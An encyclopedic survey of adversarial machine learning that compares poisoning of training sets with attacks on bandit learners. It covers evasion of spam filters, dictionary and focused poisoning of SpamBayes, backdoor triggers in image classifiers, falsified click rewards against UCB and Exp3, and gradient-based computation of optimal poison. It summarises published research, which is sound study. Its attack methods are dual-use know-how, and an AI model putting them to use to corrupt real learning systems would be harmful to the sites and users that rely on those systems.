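# Adversarial robustness in machine learning, and how attacks on bandit learners compare with poisoning of training sets

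## What can be attacked in a learning system

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep working correctly while someone deliberately manipulates its inputs or the data it learns from. Such a system learns a rule, called the model, from examples instead of having a programmer write it, and then applies the model to new cases. This works as long as the examples are reliable and the new cases resemble them, but an attacker can break either condition. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes these attacks from ordinary computer break-ins because they exploit the statistical way the system works. Supplying data that make the model learn the wrong thing or get a case wrong is an attack of this kind, while stealing a password and replacing the model is an ordinary break-in.

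### A news site and its weak points

A website that recommends articles might use a model to screen submissions from outside publishers and reject clickbait. Engineers train this model on old articles that editors have marked as acceptable or not. A separate program chooses which accepted article goes at the top of the front page and learns from the clicks that follow.

Programs of this second kind are in everyday use. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) described one for news at Yahoo. In a June 2019 talk, *Algorithmic Recommendations at The New York Times*, Coenen said that the newspaper used them in several places. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) described an online shop whose program picks and ranks seven blocks of recommendations on a page. All of these programs take the visitor's details into account, which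 the basic theory below does not.

There are three places to interfere with the site:

- A publisher can reword a clickbait article until the finished model accepts it. This is an evasion attack: the model stays as it was, and only the input changes. With images the change can be too small for a person to notice.
- Someone with access to the stored articles can add false records, or alter the editors' marks, before the next training run. This is a poisoning attack, and here the model itself comes out wrong, for every publisher.
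- Someone can falsify the clicks while the site is running. This is poisoning too, but the data are arriving one visitor at a time and the program is already acting on them.

An attacker can falsify clicks without clicking on anything. In large systems, different machines choose the article, collect the clicks and update the program. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, point out that an attacker could change the signal when the system matches a click to the article shown, or on its way to the updating module. The attacker would first have to break into the system by conventional means, which hiring people to click would not require. An attacker with this access could make sure that readers of one political camp always see articles that confirm their opinions, or that an important story never reaches certain users.

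### Batch, online and bandit learners

The damage from false data depends on what the learner observes and when it updates. A batch learner, such as the clickbait model, trains once on a complete dataset before deployment and then updates rarely or never.

An online learner updates as each item, or group of items, arrives. *Online Learning* (Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2018) illustrates a round with a spam filter. An email arrives, the filter predicts "spam" or "not spam", and the true answer comes back. The filter then measures its error and adjusts the model before the next email. It can also use the true answer to calculate how any other prediction would have fared. This makes it a full-information learner, which observes the reward of every option each round, including the ones it did not take. An investor who buys one stock each morning is also a full-information learner, because the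 evening paper prints the prices of all the others.

The front-page program, by contrast, gets feedback only on the article it shows. If it shows article A and the visitor leaves, it learns nothing about article B. A bandit learner is an online learner that picks one option (an arm) each round and sees only that option's reward. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines sees only the payout of the one he plays.

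| Learner | What it observes | When it updates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | A complete stored dataset | Once, before going into service | Clickbait model |
| Online, full-information | The reward of every option | After each item or group of items | Spam filter that learns the true label |
| Bandit | The reward of the chosen arm only | After each round or group of rounds | Front-page program |

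Some cases fall in between. When a shop sells a song at one price, it learns that the customer would also have paid less, but not whether he would have paid more. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) classifies this as partial feedback. A bandit learner can also have a warm start, meaning it begins with a log of earlier choices and rewards. An attacker can then poison that log as well as the stream of new data.

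A bandit learner's choices determine which data it collects, so an attacker who corrupts one reward can also change the data that follow. A false reward in round 10 can change the choice in round 11 and every observation from then on, whereas a false record in a stored dataset leaves the other records unchanged.

### What attackers want, know and can change

An availability attack aims to make the learner worse overall. A targeted attack aims at one chosen outcome, for instance that the model accepts one particular article; against a bandit learner the usual aim is that it keeps choosing one inferior arm, the target arm. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, say an odd phrase in the text. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of data at both ends, since the attacker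 has to put the trigger into the training set and later into the input. (NIST also lists attacks on privacy, which extract information and leave the model's behaviour alone.)

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared poisoning that makes a model worse with poisoning that plants a backdoor. They trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 small images of handwritten digits, and did the same with images of clothing. In one set of runs, they gave some training images random wrong labels. With 20% of labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression on the digits fell from 90.1% to 83.0%, while that of a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, fell only from 94.8% to 94.0%. In the other runs, they stamped a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on some training images and labelled those images as class 0. Even at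 a 5% poisoning rate, every classifier on both datasets assigned at least 96.7% of test images with the square to class 0. In these runs, accuracy on clean digits never dropped by more than 1.2 points.

The random forest was barely affected by wrong labels but was highly vulnerable to the backdoor, which a routine accuracy check would not have detected. Calling a classifier "robust" therefore means little without specifying the attacker's goal. The figures for wrong labels probably overstate the classifiers' robustness, though, because Khan and Abusaqer picked the labels at random, and a real attacker would pick the most harmful ones.

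Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the design of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and look at the results. There are many cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the design but not the fitted parameters. White-box attackers may be rare in practice, but they are the right opponents for testing a defence. Adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, depend on this sort of knowledge. In bandit problems, neither the learner nor, normally, the attacker knows how good each arm really is.

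There are also limits on what the attacker can do. For a stored dataset, the natural limit is the number or share of records he controls, and sometimes he also cannot change their labels. For an input, it is the size of the change. Both measures make sense for rewards, but they can give different results. Taking 0.1 off each of 100 rewards alters 100 records, but the changes add up to only 10. The attack cost is the total manipulation by either measure, and the attack budget is an upper limit on that cost.

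An attacker's power depends as much on when he can change the data as on how much he can change. Someone poisoning a stored dataset can examine all of it and plan every change together, while someone poisoning a stream must change data as it arrives, without knowing what comes later, and cannot revise earlier changes. For bandits, timing also matters within each round. In the corruption model, the adversary fixes his changes to all arms before seeing which arm the learner chooses. In the attack model, he sees the choice before altering the reward, so he wastes no effort on arms that weren't pulled.

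### The stochastic bandit and regret

The standard mathematical setting is the stochastic bandit, which has K arms and T rounds. Each arm i has a fixed reward distribution with a mean μᵢ that the learner does not know. In each round, the learner pulls one arm and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's distribution.

Regret is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best single arm. If μ* is the highest mean, then after T rounds

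regret = T·μ* − (the sum of the means of the arms pulled).

The gap of arm i is Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ. Each pull of arm i adds Δᵢ to the regret on average, so the expected regret is the sum, over all inferior arms, of the gap times the expected number of pulls. If the best article has mean 0.6 and the learner shows one with mean 0.4 on 30 occasions, those showings add 30 × 0.2 = 6 to the expected regret. A learner therefore keeps regret low by rarely pulling inferior arms.

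A bandit learner has difficulty avoiding inferior arms because it finds out that an arm is inferior only by pulling it. It has to both explore (try arms to learn about them) and exploit (pull the arm that looks best), and a round used for one usually contributes little to the other.

### Epsilon-greedy and UCB

In each round, an epsilon-greedy learner pulls a random arm with probability ε and otherwise pulls the arm with the best average reward so far. If ε stays at 0.1 and there are two arms, the random pulls alone give the inferior arm 5% of all rounds, or 50,000 in a million, and regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Shrinking ε over time can prevent this. With K arms and ε = cK/t in round t (capped at 1), a given arm gets a random pull with probability c/t. This adds up to about c·log T random pulls, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T is close to log T. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi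 and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that regret then grows only logarithmically, provided that c is large enough for the gaps between the arms' mean rewards. Setting c therefore requires some prior knowledge of the gaps, and in their experiments performance worsened quickly when c was badly chosen.

The UCB rule (for "upper confidence bound") needs no random pulls. The learner tries every arm once, and from then on pulls the arm with the largest value of

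average reward + 3σ√(log t / N).

Here t is the current round, N is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm so far, log is the natural logarithm, and σ measures the noise in the rewards. Formally, the rewards are sub-Gaussian, which means that large deviations from the mean are at most about as common as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ = 1/2 is always enough. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty about the arm, which shrinks as the learner pulls that arm and grows slowly while it pulls others.

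Jun and colleagues get the factor 3σ from a general rule in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) by setting its adjustable parameter α to 4.5. With this setting, the probability that the average of N rewards falls short of the true mean by more than the bonus in round t is at most 1/t^4.5, which is about 1 in 30,000 in round 10.

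Suppose the site has two articles, A with mean 0.6 and B with mean 0.4, where the reward is the share of the article that a visitor reads, and σ = 0.1. The first rounds might go like this:

| Round | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | A | 0.65 |
| 2 | – | – | B | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.65 + 0.314 = 0.964 | 0.50 + 0.314 = 0.814 | A | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.60 + 0.250 = 0.850 | 0.50 + 0.353 = 0.853 | B | 0.30 |
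| 5 | 0.60 + 0.269 = 0.869 | 0.40 + 0.269 = 0.669 | A | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.60 + 0.232 = 0.832 | 0.40 + 0.284 = 0.684 | A | 0.60 |

In round 4 the learner pulls B, even though A has the better average, because it has tried B only once and B's bonus is larger. The result is poor, so the learner doesn't pull B again for a while. If each article returns exactly its mean from then on, the learner pulls B in rounds 15, 27, 45, 71 and 108, and keeps returning to it at ever longer intervals.

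### Why an inferior arm gets only about log T pulls

For UCB the argument is short. Suppose the learner pulls an inferior arm with gap Δ in round t. Then at least one of these things must be true:

1. The best arm's average is below its true mean by more than its bonus.
2. The inferior arm's average is above its true mean by more than its bonus.
3. The inferior arm's bonus is still more than half the gap.

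If all three were false, the best arm's value would be above μ*, the inferior arm's value would be at most its own mean plus Δ, which is μ*, and the learner would have pulled the best arm. In round t, each of the first two has probability at most 1/t^3.5, allowing for every possible number of earlier pulls, and these probabilities add up to a small constant however long the site runs. The third is the inequality 3σ√(log t / N) > Δ/2, which rearranges to N < 36σ² log t / Δ². Once the learner has pulled the inferior arm that often, it pulls it again only if one of the first two is true. The expected number of inferior pulls is therefore at most about 36σ² log T / Δ², plus a constant.

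For articles A and B, this is about 125 pulls of B in a million rounds, and running for ten million rounds instead would add only about 21 more. The original version of the rule, UCB1, assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and uses the bonus √(2 log t / N). Auer and colleagues proved that its expected number of pulls of a worse arm is at most 8 log T / Δ² plus a constant. Because the gap Δ is squared, arms that are nearly as good as the best get many more pulls.

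A learner that tries every arm a fixed number of times and then commits to one has a much weaker guarantee than a learner that keeps reacting to what it sees. Even with the best choice of that number, the regret bound in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* grows roughly like T^(2/3), which is 10,000 when T, the number of rounds, is a million.

Any learner that works on every problem must pull the inferior arm a number of times that grows at least as fast as log T. A learner that gave up on B too early could not rule out that B's poor results were bad luck, and on a site where B was really the better article, it would keep losing reward in nearly every round. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give the exact limit for rewards of 0 or 1. With click rates of 0.6 and 0.4, it is about 12·log T pulls of the inferior arm for large T, which grows at the same rate as the 200·log T in the UCB1 guarantee.

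All of this assumes that the rewards reach the learner unaltered. UCB relies on the averages of the rewards it receives, so a good article whose recorded rewards are low enough also ends up with about log T pulls. An attacker can keep the article looking bad by falsifying rewards only on those few pulls, which is why the reward attacks of 2018 required so little tampering.

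## Malicious noise, spam filters and the first classification of attacks, 1985 to 2011

Researchers in three largely separate fields studied attacks on learners well before the reward attacks of 2018. Learning theorists proved limits on how many false examples any learner can tolerate, and security researchers attacked working spam filters. A third group, whose work was closest to research on bandits, studied learners that never stop updating.

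### How many false examples a learner can tolerate

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning from examples, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A true rule determines, say, which articles are clickbait, and the learner receives random articles with their correct labels. It must, with high probability, find a rule that mislabels less than a fraction ε of new articles, whatever the true rule is and whatever kinds of article are common. Valiant's *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985) extended the model to false examples, and he suspected that learning would work only if there were very few of them.

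Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, largely confirmed this. In their model, each example comes from an adversary with probability β and is otherwise genuine. The adversary may supply any example, has unlimited computing power, and knows the true rule, the distribution of articles and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if β is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For an error of 10%, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1% of examples from the adversary.

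A simplified version of their proof shows where the number comes from. Suppose the learner has narrowed the choice to two rules that disagree only about whether quizzes are clickbait. Quizzes make up 10% of honest articles, so 1,000 honest articles include 100 quizzes with the correct label. If the adversary adds 100 quizzes with the wrong label, the learner has 100 of each, and it would have the same data if the other rule were true. It can only guess, and a wrong guess means an error on 10% of articles. The adversary needed 100 of the 1,100 examples, or 9.1%. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. In general, if the rules disagree on a fraction ε of honest examples, the adversary succeeds once his share of the data, β, equals the share made up of honest examples of the disputed kind, (1 − β)ε. Solving for β gives ε/(1 + ε).

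This limit describes the worst case. For some rule and some distribution, 9.1% false data can cause an error of 10%, but it will not always do so. Learners can come fairly close to the limit. Kearns and Li showed that a learner with enough data succeeds for β below ε/4 (2.5% in the example) if it picks a rule that disagrees with as few examples as possible, though finding such a rule may take impossibly long. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that once the gap between the noise rate and the limit is small, cutting it to a tenth requires roughly a hundred times as many examples.

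Random errors do far less harm than malicious ones. For some useful kinds of rule, efficient learners can cope with any rate of randomly flipped labels below 50%.

Learners that see only one kind of example tolerate far fewer malicious errors. Suppose the rule is a conjunction of some of n yes/no features, and the learner sees only cases that satisfy it. The tolerable rate of malicious errors is then below ε/(n − 1), which is about 0.1% for 100 features and an error ε of 10%.

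In the malicious noise model, the adversary can replace only a randomly selected set of examples, while in the "nasty noise" model he chooses which ones to replace. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, found that how the two compare for efficient algorithms depends heavily on whether the learner must handle every distribution or just one fixed distribution.

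### Getting spam past a filter

Many spam filters of the early 2000s were "Bayesian". They counted how often each word appeared in a user's spam and legitimate mail, and combined these counts into a score for each new message. Vendors disagreed about whether spammers could fool such filters by padding messages with innocent words. Graham-Cumming (2006) pointed out in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that the companies that said it worked sold other kinds of filter, while the company that denied this sold a Bayesian one.

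He had tried it himself in 2004 on a filter called POPFile. When he added random words to a short spam, only 0.04% of the messages got through. His other attack used feedback from a remote image in each message, which revealed whether the message had arrived. He trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in the successful messages. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam through. He thought this attack impractical, and a user could stop it by turning off remote images.

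These two tricks were evasion attacks, since neither altered the filter, although people called such tricks "Bayesian poisoning". *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) also describes an evasion attack, since it assumes that nobody has tampered with the training data. The paper treats spam filtering as a game in which the spammer gains if a message gets through but loses something with every change made to it. The filter adds up a score for each word, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, so the spammer's best move is to add the words with the most negative scores.

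Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, it missed all 481. They then built a filter that takes the spammer's reasoning into account. For each incoming message, it identifies the spam that the spammer would have disguised as that message, and counts the probability of those originals as evidence of spam. That filter missed 93.

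The result depends on the strong assumptions that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter's word scores. It also covers only one move by each player. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue, it never reached a stable state. The filter came to treat the words the spammer added as signs of spam, so the spammer stopped using them, and the filter then treated them as innocent again. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier, and gave efficient methods for learning enough about a simple classifier to attack it.

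### Corrupting the filter itself

Graham-Cumming also tested a real poisoning attack, on a filter that retrained itself on every message using its own classifications. He sent it spam messages whose only text was a random eight-letter word. Each new word enlarged the filter's spam vocabulary, which lowered the probability it assigned to every other spam word. The attack worked, but it took 341,700 such messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, and about 7 of those would have got through without it.

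Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, did much more damage with far fewer messages by targeting legitimate mail instead. They attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter. In their "dictionary attack", the attacker sends messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The attacker needs no access to the labels, because the user correctly marks the messages as spam. When the filter retrains on them, it starts to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam.

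SpamBayes starts from this score for a word w:

score = (share of spam containing w) / (share of spam containing w + share of legitimate mail containing w).

Suppose there are 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a rare word appears in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. Its spam score is 2/22, or 0.09. After 101 attack messages containing the word are added to the spam, it appears in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.83. The same attack on a common word that appears in 50 spam and 500 legitimate messages raises its score only from 0.09 to 0.23. A few attack messages can therefore overturn the evidence from rare words, and any mailbox contains many rare words.

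The SpamBayes filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail when its training set of 10,000 messages included 101 attack messages (1%), each containing the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. Half the mail was legitimate, so these errors affected about 18% of all messages. Kearns and Li's formula gives an unavoidable error of only about 1% at that rate of malicious examples. Most of the damage therefore came from the way SpamBayes learned, and a better learner might have avoided it.

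The 1% figure also understates the size of the attack. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. Measuring mail volume would have revealed it, although Nelson and colleagues argue that the number of messages is more visible.

A "focused attack" tries to block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker guesses words the email will contain and sends spam full of them. When the attacker guessed half of the words correctly and used 100 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, SpamBayes misclassified the target email 32% of the time.

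As a defence, Nelson and colleagues trained the filter with and without each suspicious message and discarded the message if it made the filter clearly worse. In a small trial, this caught every dictionary-attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against the focused attack, which affects only how the filter classifies an email that hasn't arrived yet, so tests on existing mail can't detect it.

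There is little sign that spammers used these attacks. Mason (2008), who told the SpamBayes mailing list about the work of Nelson and colleagues, wrote that he hadn't seen spammers using such attacks. He called the work very similar to a report from Dalhousie University, where researchers had padded training spam with common words in 2004. In one of their tests, the share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67%. All of these attackers chose their words by hand or by simple rules. From 2012, researchers used optimisation to compute the most harmful training records.

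### Three ways to classify an attack

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, had meanwhile proposed a classification that put evasion and poisoning in one scheme. It has three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack changes the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the learner or looks for inputs that it gets wrong.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted, such as spam in the inbox. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless.
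- **Specificity.** This runs from targeted attacks on one or a few cases to indiscriminate attacks, where any error of the right kind will do.

| Attack | Influence | Violation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding words that get a given spam through | Exploratory | Integrity | Targeted |
| Dictionary attack on SpamBayes | Causative | Availability | Indiscriminate |
| Focused attack on one expected email | Causative | Availability | Targeted |
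| Training an intrusion detector to accept one known intrusion | Causative | Integrity | Targeted |

Later authors call causative attacks poisoning, and evasion falls under exploratory attacks. The meaning of "availability" has changed more. In this scheme it refers to the kind of harm, so the focused attack is both an availability attack and a targeted one. Later authors usually treat availability poisoning and targeted poisoning as alternatives.

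NIST's taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) descends from this scheme. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The stage replaces the old influence axis. Integrity and availability are still among the goals, along with privacy. Specificity is no longer an axis, and targeted poisoning is listed as one of the attacks on integrity.

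Barreno and colleagues briefly discussed online learners separately. They thought these might be easier to mistrain, because they change constantly and an attacker can steer the change too gradually for anyone to notice. NIST's table of contents has no heading for online, sequential or bandit learners. It divides poisoning into availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning (direct changes to the model). An attack on a stored click log and an attack on a live bandit can therefore fall under the same heading, although they may require very different amounts of effort.

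### Dragging a detector off centre

Barreno and colleagues calculated how much effort it takes to poison one simple online learner, an anomaly detector that represents each network event as a point in space. The detector accepts points within a fixed radius R of the average of its past data, rejects the rest as suspicious, and then retrains on the points it accepted. To get a particular intrusion outside the sphere accepted, the attacker places points just inside the boundary, in the direction of the intrusion. Each one pulls the centre, and the boundary with it, slightly towards the intrusion.

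If the detector starts with N points and discards none, the k-th attack point moves the centre by R/(N + k), because it is one point in an average of N + k. Each step is therefore smaller than the last. Even if the attacker supplies all the new data, moving the centre by D radii takes about N(e^D − 1) attack points, so the number needed grows exponentially with the distance.

But a detector that never forgets also adapts ever more slowly to honest changes in traffic. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, analysed detectors with a limited memory of n points. In the simplest version, each accepted point x changes the centre c by the rule

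new c = c + (x − c)/n.

A point on the boundary is at distance R from the centre, so each attack point now moves it by R/n, however many came before. The attacker's cost grows only in proportion to the distance:

| Distance moved | Attack points, detector keeps everything (N = 1,000) | Attack points, limited memory (n = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
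| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |

Both columns assume that the attacker controls all the traffic. Kloft and Laskov also considered an attacker who supplies only a fraction ν of it. Honest points then pull the centre back towards its original position, and they pull harder the further it has moved. If the centre is D radii away, the attacker moves it outwards by ν/n radii per point on average, and honest traffic moves it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance at

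D = ν/(1 − ν).

On average, the attacker can't move the centre beyond this distance, however long he continues. With 9.1% of the traffic he can move it by a tenth of a radius, and with half the traffic by a full radius. The ratio of false to honest data also determines Kearns and Li's limit, where 9.1% false examples correspond to an error of 10%. The calculation for the detector assumes that it keeps accepting all honest traffic. Once the centre has moved far enough for the detector to reject some honest traffic, the rest pulls the centre back less strongly, and the attacker can move it further.

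This detector updates constantly, but its decisions don't affect which traffic it observes, so honest traffic keeps arriving and correcting it. A bandit learner, by contrast, gets hardly any further data about an arm it has mostly stopped selecting.

### Bandits whose rewards an adversary sets

Bandit theorists were also studying adversaries by then. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) dropped the assumption that each arm has a fixed reward distribution. In their setting, an adversary assigns every arm a reward between 0 and 1 in every round, in any pattern. Regret is the total reward of the best single arm minus the learner's total reward.

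A deterministic learner, such as UCB, can fail badly here. With two arms, an adversary who knows the algorithm can predict each choice and give that arm a reward of 0 and the other arm 1. The learner earns nothing, while at least one arm must have averaged half a point or more per round. The learner therefore has to randomise. Exp3, the algorithm of Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, gives each arm a weight and usually picks arms with probability proportional to their weights, but occasionally picks one uniformly at random. If it picks an arm that had probability p and receives reward x, it records x/p for that arm and 0 for the others, then raises the arm's weight exponentially with the recorded value. Dividing by p compensates for the rounds in which the learner didn't see the arm's reward. For example, an arm with reward 0.5 and probability 0.1 is recorded as 5 one time in ten and as 0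 otherwise, which averages 0.5.

For any sequence of rewards, the expected regret of Exp3 with K arms is at most about 2.63·√(T·K·log K) if the learner knows the number of rounds T in advance. With two arms and a million rounds, this bound is about 3,100, compared with roughly 550 in UCB1's guarantee for fixed click rates of 0.6 and 0.4.

The adversary that Exp3 faces sets the rewards the learner actually earns, so Exp3 is not a defence against poisoning, though it may look like one. If the adversary gives article A a reward of 0 and article B a reward of 1, B is the better article to show in that round. In a poisoning attack, the rewards that reach the learner differ from the real ones, and the site's losses depend on the real ones.

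Suppose that visitors read 60% of article A and 40% of article B on average, and that an attacker lowers every record for A by 0.4. B's recorded average is then 0.2 higher than A's. Exp3's guarantee applies to the records, so over a million rounds the algorithm can be expected to show A at most about 15,500 times. It shows B in the other rounds, at least 98% of the total, and the site loses an average of 0.2 in real reading each time, or at least about 197,000 overall. Later attacks on Exp3-type learners exploit this gap between recorded and real rewards.

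## Poisoning a fixed training set as an optimisation problem, from 2012

An attacker can specify what the trained model should do and use an optimisation algorithm to search for training records that produce this result, instead of crafting them by hand. This approach suits attacks on batch learners because an attacker who knows the data and the learning algorithm can simulate the whole training run repeatedly. Attacking learners that update as data arrive requires a different kind of planning, which researchers began to study in 2018.

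### One false point and a straight line

The simplest case is a straight line through the origin. The learner has 100 clean points, all at x = 1, y = 1, and chooses the slope w with the smallest sum of squared errors. That slope is

w = (sum of x·y) / (sum of x²),

which here is 100/100 = 1. If the attacker adds one point at x = 10, y = −10, the top of the fraction falls by 100 and the bottom rises by 100. The slope is then 0/200 = 0, so one record in 101 has wiped out the relationship.

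The point does so much damage because it is so far out. If the learner rejects any point whose x or y is larger than 1 in size, the most harmful point left is x = 1, y = −1. Each such point subtracts only 1 from the numerator of the slope, so the attacker needs 100 of them, as many as there are clean points, to bring the slope to 0. The limit has to cover y as well as x, because a single point at x = 1, y = −100 would have the same effect.

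### The two-level problem and its gradient

With hundreds of features, nobody can see the best poisoned point by inspection. The general problem is to

choose poisoned points P that maximise A(θ),
where θ minimises the training loss on the clean points and P together.

Here θ stands for the parameters of the trained model, and A measures the attacker's success. In an availability attack, A is usually the model's loss on clean data. The problem has two levels because the learner's minimisation sits inside the attacker's maximisation. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) identifies this nesting as the main technical difficulty in computing poison. The attacker has to train a model to test each candidate, and even a 784-pixel image allows far too many candidates to test them all. The attacker therefore needs the gradient of A with respect to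 a poisoning point to know which direction to move it.

The learner's optimality condition determines how θ changes when the attacker moves his point. At the end of training, the derivative of the training loss with respect to θ is zero. If the attacker moves his point slightly and the learner retrains, the derivative is zero again. The direct effect of the move on this derivative must therefore cancel the effect of the resulting change in θ.

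For the straight line with one poisoned point (x, y), the optimality condition is

w(100 + x²) − (100 + xy) = 0.

A small change dx alters the left side by (2wx − y)·dx directly, and by (100 + x²)·dw through the slope. These add up to zero, so

dw/dx = (y − 2wx) / (100 + x²).

Suppose the attacker fixes y at −10 and starts at x = 1, where the slope is 90/101 = 0.891. The formula gives dw/dx = −0.117, so moving the point to x = 2 should lower the slope by about 0.12. Retraining with the point at x = 2 gives a slope of 0.769, which is 0.122 lower. The attacker multiplies dw/dx by the effect of the slope on A, moves the point a little in the direction that increases A, lets the learner retrain, and repeats.

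With many parameters, the calculation is the same in matrix form. If g is the vector of first derivatives of the training loss with respect to θ, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, then

dθ/dx = −H⁻¹ · ∂g/∂x.

Solving this system for a model with p parameters takes on the order of p³ operations, according to *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020). A computer can easily do the roughly 500 million operations needed for a linear classifier of 784-pixel images, but the computation is infeasible for a deep network with millions of parameters, so attacks on such networks rely on approximations.

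Gradient ascent also finds only a local maximum, so the result depends on where the attacker starts. In the example, an attacker who starts at x = 1 ends at about x = 24.1, where the fitted slope is −0.21 and the average squared error on the clean points is 1.46. An attacker who starts at x = −1 stops at about x = −4.1, where the fitted slope is 1.21 and the error is only 0.04, because any small move from there weakens the attack.

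### A single image against a support vector machine

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) applied this gradient method to a popular type of classifier. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible, with a penalty for each training point inside the margin or on the wrong side. Points outside the margin on the correct side do not affect the boundary.

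The attack starts with a copy of a real example and flips its label. It then repeatedly retrains the SVM, computes the gradient of the loss on a separate validation set, and moves the point one step. The gradient is valid only while every training point keeps its position relative to the margin (on it, outside it or violating it), so the steps have to be tiny.

Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images and one attack image. In the runs they show, the error rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. The lower figures already include the unoptimised attack image with its flipped label, so the increase came entirely from changing its pixels. The finished images look like blends of the two digits. For instance, the bottom of a 7 labelled "1" straightened to resemble a 1.

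For comparison, when Khan and Abusaqer mislabelled 20% of their digits at random, a linear SVM lost only 5.0 percentage points of accuracy. The attack is not the only difference between the two experiments, and a model trained on 100 images is easy to disrupt. Even so, the results suggest that the design of the poison can matter more than the amount.

Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the training data, though he could use similar data of his own instead. They considered his need to control the label of the point he adds a more serious limitation. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes did not require control over labels.

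### Teaching the learner a chosen model

An attacker may want the learner to produce a particular model rather than just a bad one. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) describes the general problem of finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. A teacher who knows how a student learns could use the solution to design the ideal lesson, and an attacker who knows the learning algorithm could use it to design a poisoned training set.

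In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) formulated this as a two-level problem. The attacker alters existing records to minimise the sum of two terms: the distance between the trained model and the attacker's target, and the size of the changes to the data. Mei and Zhu solved the problem using the gradient from the optimality condition.

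In one experiment, an SVM predicted the quality of 1,600 wines from 11 measurements, and the attacker wanted alcohol to appear to be the only measurement that affected quality. The computed attack reached the target model with an effort score of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler method that moved each wine's data point separately. In another experiment, the attacker wanted a spam filter trained on 4,601 emails to ignore the word "credit". The computed attack achieved this with an effort score of 232, compared with 390 for setting the word's frequency to zero in every email.

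Mei and Zhu's third case shows that the best attack depends heavily on how the attacker's effort is measured. The data are the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A fitted line falls by about 0.1 days per year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend by falsifying the counts. If he minimises the sum of squared changes, the best attack tilts the whole series, taking up to 5 days off the early years and adding up to 5 to the late ones. If he minimises the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters only one year. By Mei and Zhu's formula, that year has to change by about 170 days, which anyone looking at the table would notice. The tilt changes 100 records by a total of about 255 days, but no single record looks wrong.

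Mei and Zhu's attacks are not certain to be optimal, despite the title of their paper. Mei and Zhu stated that their SVM problem was convex, which would rule out inferior local solutions like the one at x = −4.1. They later told Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, whose work on defences is described below, that the convexity claim was incorrect.

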